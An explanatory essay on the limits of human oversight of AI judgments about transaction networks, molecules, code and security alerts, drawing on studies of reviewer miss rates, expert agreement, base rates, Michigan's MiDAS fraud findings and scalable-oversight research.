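# How to oversee AI judgments about networks, molecules, code and transactions that people cannot read

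## What makes some data impossible to inspect

Banks, drug companies, software firms and security teams now use AI systems to judge material that no person reads in full. A bank's system flags accounts that probably belong to money launderers. A chemistry model predicts whether a compound is toxic. The overseer is the person or team who still has to accept or reject these judgments.

The data discussed here is structured, which means that its meaning lies in the relations between many items. For example, four hundred payments between the same twelve accounts may mean a lot even if each payment means very little on its own. One can usually write such data as a graph, a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Accounts and transfers form a graph, as do atoms and bonds, or computers and logins.

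### What the AI decides and what the overseer sees

Money mules are bank customers who receive criminal money and pass it on. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, trained a detector on a released dataset of about 400 million transactions from five years of Indian bank records. The detector estimates the probability that each account is a mule account. Accounts above a threshold are flagged, and the rest are cleared. Analysts receive a queue of high-scoring accounts and work down it as far as their hours allow.

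*MolReps* (Deng and Morris, 2026) lists property prediction, drug discovery and reaction planning among the jobs that chemists now give to language models. When a model predicts a property such as solubility or toxicity, the chemist gets only a number, or a yes or no, next to a drawing or a line of text that stands for the molecule, and toxicity isn't visible in the drawing.

For code, the overseer is a developer who supervises an agent, a program that plans and makes changes across a codebase on its own. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 such developers, most of them with seven or more years of programming experience. The developers said agent-written code was hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large company, so the interviews can't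 show how common this is. But they were heavy users at well-resourced firms, and less experienced reviewers probably do no better.

Security teams look for lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one computer uses it to get into others. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) presents a system in which a trained model reads the graph of logins and picks the next investigative step. A language model then summarises the result in a short narrative, a second language model criticises it, and a person clicks to approve. The median time for the full cycle, including human approval, was 6.3 seconds, which is enough time to read a sentence or two.

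In supply chains, the AI mostly guesses at undisclosed links. *C-MAG* (2025) covers systems that estimate how likely two firms are to be connected, and mentions an existing graph of over 40,000 companies. Newer systems such as *Helicase* (2026) use language-model agents to uncover hidden links between products and their ingredients. The overseer sees a claimed link and perhaps one or two supporting documents. *Neurosymbolic Feature Extraction for Identifying Forced Labor in Supply Chains* (Wang, Montabon and Rozier, 2025) points out that data on illicit supply chains are also sparse, and that people often corrupt them on purpose to hide what is going on. An overseer cannot recover removed information by inspecting the records that remain.

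### Size, encoding and non-local properties

Three different things stop a person from reading such data, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The plainest obstacle is size. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026) prepared a well-known set of login records from the Los Alamos National Laboratory for testing intrusion detectors. It covers 16,159 computers and 369.6 million events, of which 702 are malicious. Someone who read one event per second, day and night, would need almost twelve years. Bad items make up a far larger share of payments, but they are still rare. In *TRACK*, Lim, Tae and colleagues (2026) count 14,190 flagged transactions among 4.7 million in a real interbank network. Size also limits software. Vallabhaneni and colleagues argue that no current language model can take in the login graph of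 a mid-sized company at the detail needed to follow an intruder, and that a model that runs out of room guesses. Hiring more readers would solve the problem of size if every bad item were recognisable on sight.

Encoding can make even a tiny amount of data hard to read. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, has eight atoms, and chemists can store it as the string CC(=O)O. This notation is called SMILES, and Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) explain it in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*. A program goes through the molecule and writes a symbol for each atom. Parentheses enclose a side branch, and a pair of matching numbers marks two atoms that join to close a ring. The string for acetic acid therefore describes a carbon, a second carbon attached to it, a branch with a double-bonded oxygen, and one more oxygen on that second carbon. The hydrogens are implicit. A beginner can follow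 this, but in a drug with forty atoms and several rings, two neighboring atoms may appear at opposite ends of the string.

The encoding also affects how accurately language models answer. Runcie and colleagues asked GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, to count the bonds on the shortest path between two atoms. For the same molecules, it answered 98.5% of the questions correctly from an explicit list of atoms and bonds, 92.2% from SMILES, and 82.7% from the systematic chemical name. Deng and Morris trained a small open model to translate between chemical notations, then tested it on molecules it had not seen in training. Training raised the share of well-formed answers from 20% to 58%, but among those, the share that described the right molecule fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.1%. This result should worry a reviewer more, because the model learned to write answers that look valid but are usually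 wrong.

A table of account numbers is hard to read for a similar reason. In the Indian bank data, an address is just an identifier. It matters only when another account has the same one, and nobody scrolling through 96,000 accounts will notice that two share an address.

The third obstacle is that some properties are non-local, meaning that no small part of the data shows them by itself. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, give an example from a real program. A function divides the size of its input by a number called num_splits, which it gets from whatever code calls it. If the number is ever zero, the program crashes. The function is short and readable, but a reader can't tell from it alone whether the crash can happen, because that depends on whether every caller rules out zero. In the datasets that researchers use most for detecting vulnerabilities, Risse and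 colleagues found that more than 90% of functions can't be judged without seeing the code around them. Many functions labeled "secure" would be vulnerable if other code called them in an unsafe way.

AI detectors still score well on those datasets while looking at one function at a time. Risse and colleagues trained a simple model on only word counts, discarding the structure of the code, and it did about as well as the best detectors. So a high score on these datasets is not evidence that a detector finds security flaws. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) therefore reports potential vulnerabilities along with the conditions under which they would be real, instead of giving a single yes-or-no verdict on each function.

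Laundering is, almost by design, visible only across many transfers. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) lists common patterns such as the fan-out, in which one account pays many, and the cycle, in which money returns to where it started. Each transfer in such a pattern can look ordinary. Ahmad and Deodhar describe a mule's activity as a salary-sized credit, a debit the same day, and a cash withdrawal. Extra staff don't solve this. If a bank divided its transfers among a thousand careful clerks, they would check every transfer properly and still miss the ring, because each clerk would see only one piece of it.

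### Four kinds of claim

What an overseer can check also depends on what the AI claims.

"These five accounts move money in a circle" is a claim that something exists. The AI can list the five transfers, and a clerk can look them up and confirm that the money arrives before it leaves again. That takes five lookups however many accounts the bank has.

"This code has no vulnerability" is a claim that something is absent, so no single piece of the code can confirm it. One vulnerability is enough to refute it, but confirming it means checking every place where a flaw could be, and every combination of places if a flaw could span several. Clearing an account of suspicion is also a claim of absence, which is easy to forget because nobody reviews cleared accounts.

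An overseer can't judge a score or ranking from one case. If the AI gives an account a 70% chance of being a mule and the account turns out to be sound, the score may still have been reasonable. The overseer needs many accounts with known outcomes, and must also consider how the bank will use the scores. Ahmad and Deodhar compared their graph-based detector with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. XGBoost's first hundred alerts included 99 mules and the graph-based detector's included 92, so a team with time for only a hundred alerts would do better with XGBoost. Over the first five hundred alerts, the graph-based detector found more mules, 340 to XGBoost's 281.

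An investigator can't settle judgments of meaning or intent, such as "this is laundering", from the transfers alone. A family business that pays itself through its own subsidiaries may produce the same circle of transfers as a criminal ring. Ahmad and Deodhar note that some mules never learn what their account was used for. In Lim and colleagues' benchmark, a flagged transfer marks the accounts at both ends, and they warn that the mark doesn't establish that both holders are culpable. To decide that, an investigator needs evidence from outside the graph, such as invoices or an interview.

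Real alerts tend to mix these claims. For example, "Account 7 launders money through this ring, score 0.93" combines a claim that the ring exists, a score and a judgment about intent. An investigator can easily confirm that the ring exists, and may then sign off on the laundering claim even though nobody has checked it.

### An invented bank

Suppose a bank has 2 million accounts with 40 million transfers between them. An AI flags 1,000 accounts and clears the rest. The bank's investigators can fully examine 300 accounts a month, so they would need more than three months to examine the flagged accounts and about 555 years to examine all 2 million.

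To name the possible errors, we can assume that 2,000 of the accounts launder money and that the AI has flagged 800 of them, although the bank does not know this.

| | Launders money | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Cleared | 1,200 | 1,997,800 | 1,999,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,998,000 | 2,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually bad, here 0.1%. The 200 sound accounts that the AI flagged are false alarms, and the 1,200 launderers that it cleared are misses. Investigators will find the false alarms as they work through the queue, but nobody plans to open the almost two million cleared accounts that include the misses.

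This AI is right about 99.93% of accounts but misses 60% of the launderers. A system that cleared everybody would be right about 99.9%, so accuracy is close to useless as a measure when the base rate is low. A low rate of false alarms can also do a lot of damage. A different AI that caught all 2,000 launderers but wrongly flagged 1% of the sound accounts would raise 19,980 false alarms. Only one flag in eleven would be real, and the investigators would have six years of work.

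Larroche's intrusion data show how bad this gets in practice. The best of three detectors ranked a randomly chosen malicious event above a randomly chosen harmless one about 98% of the time, but its average precision, the share of alerts that are real, averaged over stricter and looser settings, was only 0.09%. The detector's developers had reported 32% on a version of the data that left out many harmless events. However, nearly all the malicious events came from one computer in a single simulated break-in, so a team that caught a few of them could trace the rest.

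Ahmad and Deodhar had an easier base rate. Mules made up 2.6% of their accounts, so clearing every account would be 97.4% accurate. They tested their detector on 14,110 accounts held out of training, 373 of which were confirmed mules. It caught 337 and missed 36, with 68 false alarms. Those are good results, but the labels come from past investigations, so any ring that investigators never found is labeled normal. The detector learned in training to treat such rings as normal, and the test doesn't count them among the 36 misses.

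### Scalable oversight and the available checks

Scalable oversight is the problem of checking the work of an AI system that is more capable than its overseer, or that produces more than the overseer can examine. A solution has to use little human effort per judgment and still catch the errors that matter.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that decides, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken. An expert could read all the pages, but that is a lot of work for a single verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players. That person can see the whole board but lacks the skill to judge the move. An investigator at the invented bank has a different problem.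 They may understand laundering better than the AI does, but they have no way to look at 40 million transfers.

Practice is some way behind the research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that labs increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may then struggle to verify that oversight.

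If reading the data unaided isn't good enough, the bank has six other checks. It can demand a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm an answer without redoing the work. It can check a random sample of the AI's decisions. It can give investigators tools, including critics (AI systems that look for faults in another system's answer) and drawings of the network. It can use decomposition, which splits the judgment into smaller questions that people can answer, or debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. It can also wait and compare the AI's judgments with what happened.

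## How reliably experts judge code and molecules

Unlike networks and transactions, code and molecules still look readable. A function fits on a screen, a drawing of a drug molecule fits on a page, and both fields have experts who read them professionally. If those experts judged reliably, an overseer could hire enough of them and skip most of the other checks.

Studies of expert judgment measure error and disagreement. Researchers can count errors only if they know the right answer, usually because they planted a flaw themselves. They can count disagreements between experts without knowing who is right, but experts who always agree may still share a mistake.

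### Reviewers and a planted flaw

In most software teams, a second developer reads each proposed change before it joins the main program, a practice called code review. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested how well reviewers catch a type of flaw that takes little security expertise to spot, in which a program accepts outside input without checking it. They asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. They told the participants that the study was about code review and did not mention security.

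Each reviewer got one of two versions of the program at random. In one version, the program pasted a user's text straight into a database query. This allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the database runs them. In the other version, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Both flaws have the same cause and much the same fix, and reviewers could find either from the code on the screen, but SQL injection is a textbook attack, whereas reviewers had to come up with the idea of a negative number themselves.

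After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what type, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

These count as errors because the researchers knew where the flaw was. In some ways, the conditions favored the reviewers. Most had at least three years of professional experience, the researchers dropped people who skimmed, and reviewers in ordinary jobs have no guarantee that there is a flaw to find. But the participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, reading unfamiliar code, and a reviewer who knows the project may do better. The experiment also doesn't measure the false alarm rate, because every version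 contained a real vulnerability.

Years of professional experience made no significant difference to whether reviewers found the vulnerability. Reviewers did better if they reviewed code often, or if they habitually thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own code. About half of the participants found an ordinary bug that the researchers had planted in the same change, but finding it did not predict finding the vulnerability. Eight of those who missed the vulnerability, an unchecked number, said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for it.

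One reason reviewers miss security defects is that they aren't looking for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 practitioners what they focus on when they review code, and only nine mentioned security. When the survey then brought up security, 111 said they always consider it. Records of real reviews fit the first answer better. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, searched 432,585 review comments from four large open-source projects for security terms and found 614 that identified a security defect, or about one in 700. We can't calculate a miss rate from this, because nobody knows how many defects there were to find. The same paper summarises a later experiment by Braz and others, in which explicitly telling reviewers to concentrate on security greatly raised their chance of finding a vulnerability,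 but also giving them a security checklist did not raise it further.

An overseer should therefore give the instruction, which takes only one sentence. But the instruction can't give reviewers an idea they don't already have. Two thirds of the reviewers given the unchecked number missed it even when they knew something was wrong.

Another remedy is to add reviewers. Braz and colleagues cite an older study by Edmundson and others, in which reviewers who searched web applications specifically for security flaws were also not very effective. Braz and Bacchelli report the conclusion that a piece of code may need several reviewers before one of them finds the flaw, which can make manual review impractical. At the first-review success rates above, if each reviewer's chance of success were independent of the others', three reviewers would be enough to find the SQL injection at least 90% of the time,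 but finding the unchecked number as reliably would take ten. These estimates are optimistic because reviewers have similar training and read similar textbooks, so they will probably overlook the same flaws.

### Defects that escaped review

Experiments with planted flaws use small, self-contained changes. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examines what reviewers miss in a large project, Chromium OS, an open-source operating system with more than 41 million lines of code. The study uses a case-control design, which medical researchers use to study the causes of disease. Researchers start with two groups whose outcomes are already known and look back for differences between them.

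The first group was 516 reviews in which a reviewer caught a security defect. For the second, the researchers took 239 security defects that the project had fixed later and traced them through its history to the changes that introduced them, which gave 374 reviews that had let a defect through. The researchers filled each group by a separate search, so the second group's 42% share of the combined total is not the rate at which reviewers miss security defects. Defects that nobody has discovered yet are in neither group.

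The design can show which defects reviewers miss. Reviewers tended to catch flaws that were visible in a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function or a wrong buffer size. They tended to miss flaws that required them to run the code or understand a larger part of it, such as how long a resource stays in use or how the program manages authentication. They also tended to miss the absence of input checks, as in the vacation experiment.

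Reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when the change touched more directories, and more likely to catch it when the review took longer. Oddly, developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a defect. Perhaps experienced reviewers get the hardest changes, or too many changes to review. The study can't separate these explanations, but it gives overseers a reason not to assume that a senior reviewer's approval is safer.

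### More code than reviewers can read

People wrote the code in all of these studies. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested whether reviewers read more carefully when they think an AI wrote the code. 32 practitioners each reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. Human developers had written all of the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

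Participants looked at labeled code for longer. The label added about five seconds to a six-line passage that normally took 15, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex passage of 25 lines. But it did not change how far their eyes jumped between resting points. Shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than scanning, so the researchers concluded that participants spent more time without reading more thoroughly, although many participants believed they had been more thorough.

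The researchers put faults into the files but chose not to score who found them, so this study measures attention and does not directly measure error. The extra time may have helped, because Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs.

Reviewers have less time for each line of code because there is much more code to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analyses public code from 224 organisations with AI projects, comparing early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. The median regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code in the later period. Other developers still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The figure was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, although that gap disappears if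 each contributor counts equally. Comments from human reviewers fell much further, to 36% of the early 2024 rate per thousand lines reviewed for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from 42 accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes per quarter.

Output has almost tripled, so less reading is the simpler explanation for the drop in comments. But reviewers may be reading changes closely and have nothing to say, and AI tools may now clean up the small faults that used to attract comments.

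*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller record from one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged (added to the main program) within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of changes had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so the average load per reviewer had doubled.

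The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month both before and after the push. Almost all of the extra reviews were approvals without comments.

### How much a flat revert rate proves

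Developers can revert, or undo, a merged change that turns out to be bad. As human review declined at this company, the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. A manager could reasonably question how useful the review had been.

There is a decent case for taking this at face value. If thinner review had let through a lot of broken code, someone would have had to undo it, and there was time for that to happen over many months and tens of thousands of changes. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, less than the factor of 1.8 for changes of all kinds. He and colleagues also checked what developers did in the first one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change. They were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

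A low revert rate is much weaker as evidence that review worked. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Suppose a firm merges 1,000 changes a month. Twenty break something immediately and the team reverts them, while ten others contain a security hole that nobody notices. The revert rate is 2%. A year later the firm merges 2,000 changes a month, and its reviewers have stopped reading closely. Now 40 changes break something immediately and are reverted, while 60 others contain an unnoticed hole. The revert rate is still 2%, although the share of changes with an unnoticed hole has tripled from 1% to 3%.

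However, bug fixes per developer at the company grew by a factor of 2.6, considerably faster than changes overall. Some of those fixes may have been for old faults that nobody had had time to fix, and some may have been for new AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell the two apart because they had no access to the company's records of reported issues.

Even if quality held steady, human reviewers might not deserve the credit. People read less and reverts did not rise, but the AI reviewers may have taken over the work, or the new code may have had fewer faults to begin with. Human review may also never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, which the vacation experiment makes plausible. To find out which of these is true, a company has to plant flaws or examine some of the merged changes in full.

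### Two chemists and the same reaction

Flaws are harder to plant in chemistry. *FREA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of chemical reactions for testing AI systems that decide which proposed reactions are worth a chemist's time. The researchers asked two language models to edit recorded reactions so that they would no longer work, but chemists who examined 87 of the results judged 32 to be feasible. Because the researchers could not reliably make wrong answers, they had to rely on expert labels and find out how far the experts agreed.

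The two experts were a pharmacy professor and a postdoctoral chemist, both with laboratory experience. A reaction counted as feasible if the proposal listed every essential ingredient and some reasonable set of conditions would give the product in a form a chemist could isolate. The two practiced on 50 proposals, discussed their disagreements, and helped tighten the written rules. Then each labeled 759 reactions without seeing the other's labels or knowing where a reaction came from.

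| First chemist | Second chemist: feasible | Second chemist: infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 255 | 77 |
| Infeasible | 90 | 336 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |

They gave the same label to 591 reactions, or 77.9%. But two people who guess will also agree some of the time, and how often depends on how unevenly they use the labels.

Suppose two investigators at the invented bank review the same 100 accounts and each flags ten. If they chose at random, they would on average both flag one account and both clear 81, agreeing on 82. Suppose they instead both flag three accounts and both clear 83, agreeing on 86. Although they agree on 86% of the accounts, each has cleared seven of the ten that the other flagged. Their agreement exceeds chance by only four accounts out of a possible 18.

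Cohen's kappa is that fraction, here 4/18, or 0.22. In general, if p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from luck, then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The chemists' labels were split fairly evenly between feasible and infeasible, so they would have agreed only 50.5% of the time by chance. Their kappa was (0.779 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.55. This was far better than the two investigators' kappa, even though the chemists' raw agreement was lower. Reporting expert agreement on rare events without correcting for chance probably makes the experts look more reliable than they are.

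A kappa of 0.55 is moderate on the scale that Paul and colleagues use. In their study of Chromium OS, two inspectors judged whether each review comment had identified a security defect, and their kappa was 0.94. Somebody had already pointed out the problem to those inspectors, and the developer had usually responded, whereas the chemists had to work out for themselves whether a reaction could succeed.

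### From disagreement to error

The chemists' disagreements set a minimum for their average error rate. The two gave opposite labels to 167 reactions, not counting one that a chemist marked as uncertain. If each of those 167 reactions has a right answer, one of the chemists was wrong each time, which makes at least 167 errors in 1,518 judgments, or 11% on average. The disagreements don't set a maximum, because both chemists may be wrong about some of the 591 reactions on which they agreed.

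Nobody ran the reactions to check the chemists' judgments. The benchmark includes 93 reactions from laboratory records in which the yield was zero, and the chemists judged 79 of them feasible. They may still have been right, because a reaction that fails under one set of conditions may work under another. But the labels are opinions about proposed reactions, and Yu and colleagues state that a feasible label doesn't guarantee success in the laboratory.

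The published labels also make the experts appear to agree more than they did. The chemists resolved 119 of their disagreements in joint review, and the benchmark leaves out the 49 that remained, so it gives one definite answer for each reaction.

This affects how an overseer should read an AI system's score. Yu and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of feasible reactions that a system accepts and the share of infeasible ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The best system, the language model Claude Opus 5, averaged 68% across the benchmark's four sources of reactions. Scoring either chemist against the other in the same way, using the table above, gives only about 78%. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover slightly different reactions and average them differently. Still, 78% is a more sensible target than 100%, and a system that scored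 much higher might just have learned one chemist's habits.

### Telling AI molecules from real ones

Chemists also review compounds that AI systems have designed. Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark to Bench*, replayed nine past drug projects from three pharmaceutical companies. They gave their AI agent a few of each project's compounds, withheld the rest, and had the agent propose new ones. Four chemists then looked at 12 pairs of structures, each made up of one of the agent's proposals and a similar withheld compound, and had to say which one came from the AI.

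None of the four did measurably better than chance. In 11 further questions, they chose which of several compounds to test next and showed no preference for the real ones. They also read five of the agent's explanations of how a compound's structure affects its properties and found them broadly plausible but incomplete.

The test was so small that it could easily have missed a modest ability to spot AI compounds. A chemist who guesses will get about six of the 12 pairs right, and needs ten before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. The test also measured whether chemists could tell the agent's compounds from real ones, not whether they judged the molecules correctly. A competent chemist should score at chance if the agent's compounds are as good as the real ones, but the same score is alarming if they are much worse, because it means that bad proposals can pass an expert's inspection. The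 study doesn't distinguish these cases, since nobody made the agent's compounds and measured them, and every property reported for them is a prediction.

It did find that a project's success depended mainly on how accurate those predictions were. The predictions became less reliable as the agent moved toward molecules unlike those the prediction models were trained on. A chemist who sees only a drawing of a compound cannot tell how much it differs from the training molecules.

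## How reliably people review machine alerts and forecasts

The code reviewers and chemists in these studies formed their own opinions from the material. In banks, benefit offices and security teams, a machine usually produces a judgment first, and a person then confirms or overrides it. That person can correct the machine's mistakes, but can also do harm by overruling it when it is right.

### Money-laundering alerts

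Banks use software to flag suspicious payments. A bank officer then dismisses each alert or reports it to the national authorities. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), for example, checks incoming transactions against 70 to 100 fixed rules, and any transaction that matches a rule produces an alert.

Most alerts are false alarms. That case study quotes a figure of over 90%, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) puts it as high as 98%. A paper from Swift, which runs the messaging network that banks use for payments, gives a range of 70% to 95%. It also reports that only 2% to 10% of alerts lead to a report, and that fewer than 10% of those reports are of immediate use to law enforcement. At a bank with 10,000 alerts and a reporting rate of 5%, investigators would dismiss 9,500 alerts and send 500 reports, of which fewer than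 50 would be immediately useful.

None of this measures how often the investigators are wrong. A bank normally counts an alert as false when an investigator dismisses it, so if the investigator dismisses a real launderer, the bank records another false alarm. Outsiders rarely correct these errors, partly because laundering has no direct victim who might complain. The authorities can't give feedback on alerts that the bank dismissed, and according to the Swift paper, they give little even on the reports they receive.

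A bank can look for these misses itself. The bank in the case study tested a setup that automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts and had a dedicated team review the closed alerts. Such a team can find launderers whose alerts the model scored too low, but not those whose payments never triggered a rule.

Reporting standards also differ between banks. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) found that US banks under more pressure to make a profit adopt laxer reporting policies, which attract criminal customers. A large number of reports is poor evidence that a bank is strict. Banks filed more reports in counties where they faced more competition and earned less, apparently because there was more suspicious activity to report.

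FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, states that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. It tells examiners to concentrate on a bank's policies and procedures, and to review some individual decisions as well. An examiner who does this will learn whether investigators follow the bank's rules, which is easier to establish than whether they reach the right answer. *The anti-money laundering risk assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes an emphasis on box-ticking over case-by-case judgment as a common theme in research on how experts assess laundering risk.

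Better software can shorten the queue of alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that finds money mules and gives analysts a written explanation of each alert. In its first month with a team of three analysts, the yield rate, roughly the share of alerts worth pursuing, was over 89%, compared with 61% for the older rules. Even 61% is far higher than expected from industry estimates, so banks probably don't all count false alarms in the same way. And if the analysts' own verdicts determine the yield, persuasive explanations could raise it even if the system catches no more mules.

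### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Michigan is a rare case in which officials later reopened a computer system's decisions in bulk. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud in unemployment claims and set penalties. MiDAS decided many cases alone and referred others to an investigator.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that the accused had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for the two groups separately.

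| | Computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier stage. That rate reflects 20,965 wrong findings among the first 22,427 that the state reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and describes a $20 million settlement almost nine years later.

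Investigators may have rejected far more or far fewer than half of the wrong findings they reviewed. The state's figures are consistent with both, because the table includes only cases that ended in a fraud penalty and leaves out everyone whom an investigator cleared. Suppose the investigators received the same mix of cases as the computer handled alone, with 85 wrong findings in every 100, and kept all 15 of the right ones. For 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, they must have rejected 73 of the 85. But nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and if MiDAS sent investigators the stronger cases, they may have approved nearly everything they saw.

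About 9,900 of the findings that the state reversed had gone to an investigator first. An interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for the first 6,872 of these reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks. The average is $500 a week, so the person appears to have earned wages while claiming benefits. An investigator who looks at the same average will reach the same wrong conclusion, however careful they are.

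The investigator needs a weekly breakdown from the employer to find the mistake, and the agency said employers often didn't supply one. Another 15% of the reversals happened because staff managed to contact the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information had reached the agency after its original decision, and nobody had taken it into account.

A reversal doesn't always mean the claimant was owed the money. According to the final review, most of the people whose findings the state reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, as the system had determined, but had not intended to commit fraud.

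### Security analysts and their alarms

Large organisations monitor their computer networks from a security operations center, where analysts review alarms from automatic tools. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centers, then interviewed 21 from seven centers. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, two disagreed, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Even so, 18 thought that people must stay involved in detecting possible attacks and in the first analysis of them.

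In the interviews, analysts attributed most of their false positives to what they call benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects something the organisation has decided to tolerate. For instance, a tool may report an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old system needs it. To dismiss that alarm correctly, an analyst has to know about the old system, and the tool usually doesn't have that information.

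Analysts can get used to dismissing alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, in which intruders installed software to steal customers' card data. A new $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but security staff had turned that feature off. Most security centers avoid automatic action because they don't trust the tools enough to risk disrupting the business.

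The evidence above comes from analysts' own accounts and one famous failure. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested decisions directly. Twelve full-time analysts at one European center each judged six cases from their own network, using their normal tools. Each analyst had 30 minutes in total to say whether each case was a real threat and why.

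The analysts answered correctly 60 times out of 72. Only two of the six cases were real threats, so calling everything a false alarm would have produced 48 correct answers. The analysts recognized the real threats 19 times out of 24, and one of the five misses was a blank answer.

Their explanations were much worse. Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm set off by software developers' traffic, but only one could explain why the traffic was harmless. Some said afterwards that it had just looked normal. The researchers had to judge what counted as a good explanation, and analysts in a hurry may have understood more than they wrote. Still, analysts who rely on whether traffic looks normal will miss attacks that resemble ordinary activity.

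Many participants complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the company's equipment database. The three who did best compared several log fields, looked machines up in that database and searched for related events. They came from different kinds of jobs, and participants with more experience or confidence did not reliably give better explanations. One of the three weakest participants finished in 18 minutes and was highly confident.

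The easiest case to explain was a scheduled security scan that had set off alarms. All 12 analysts correctly dismissed the alarms, and eight gave the right reason, because the equipment database identified the machine as a scanner. Keeping such a database up to date may help analysts more than telling them to concentrate.

### When planners override a forecast

In supply chains, software predicts demand from past sales, and a planner may adjust the forecast before the company orders stock. The planner can later compare the adjusted forecast with actual sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments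 were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

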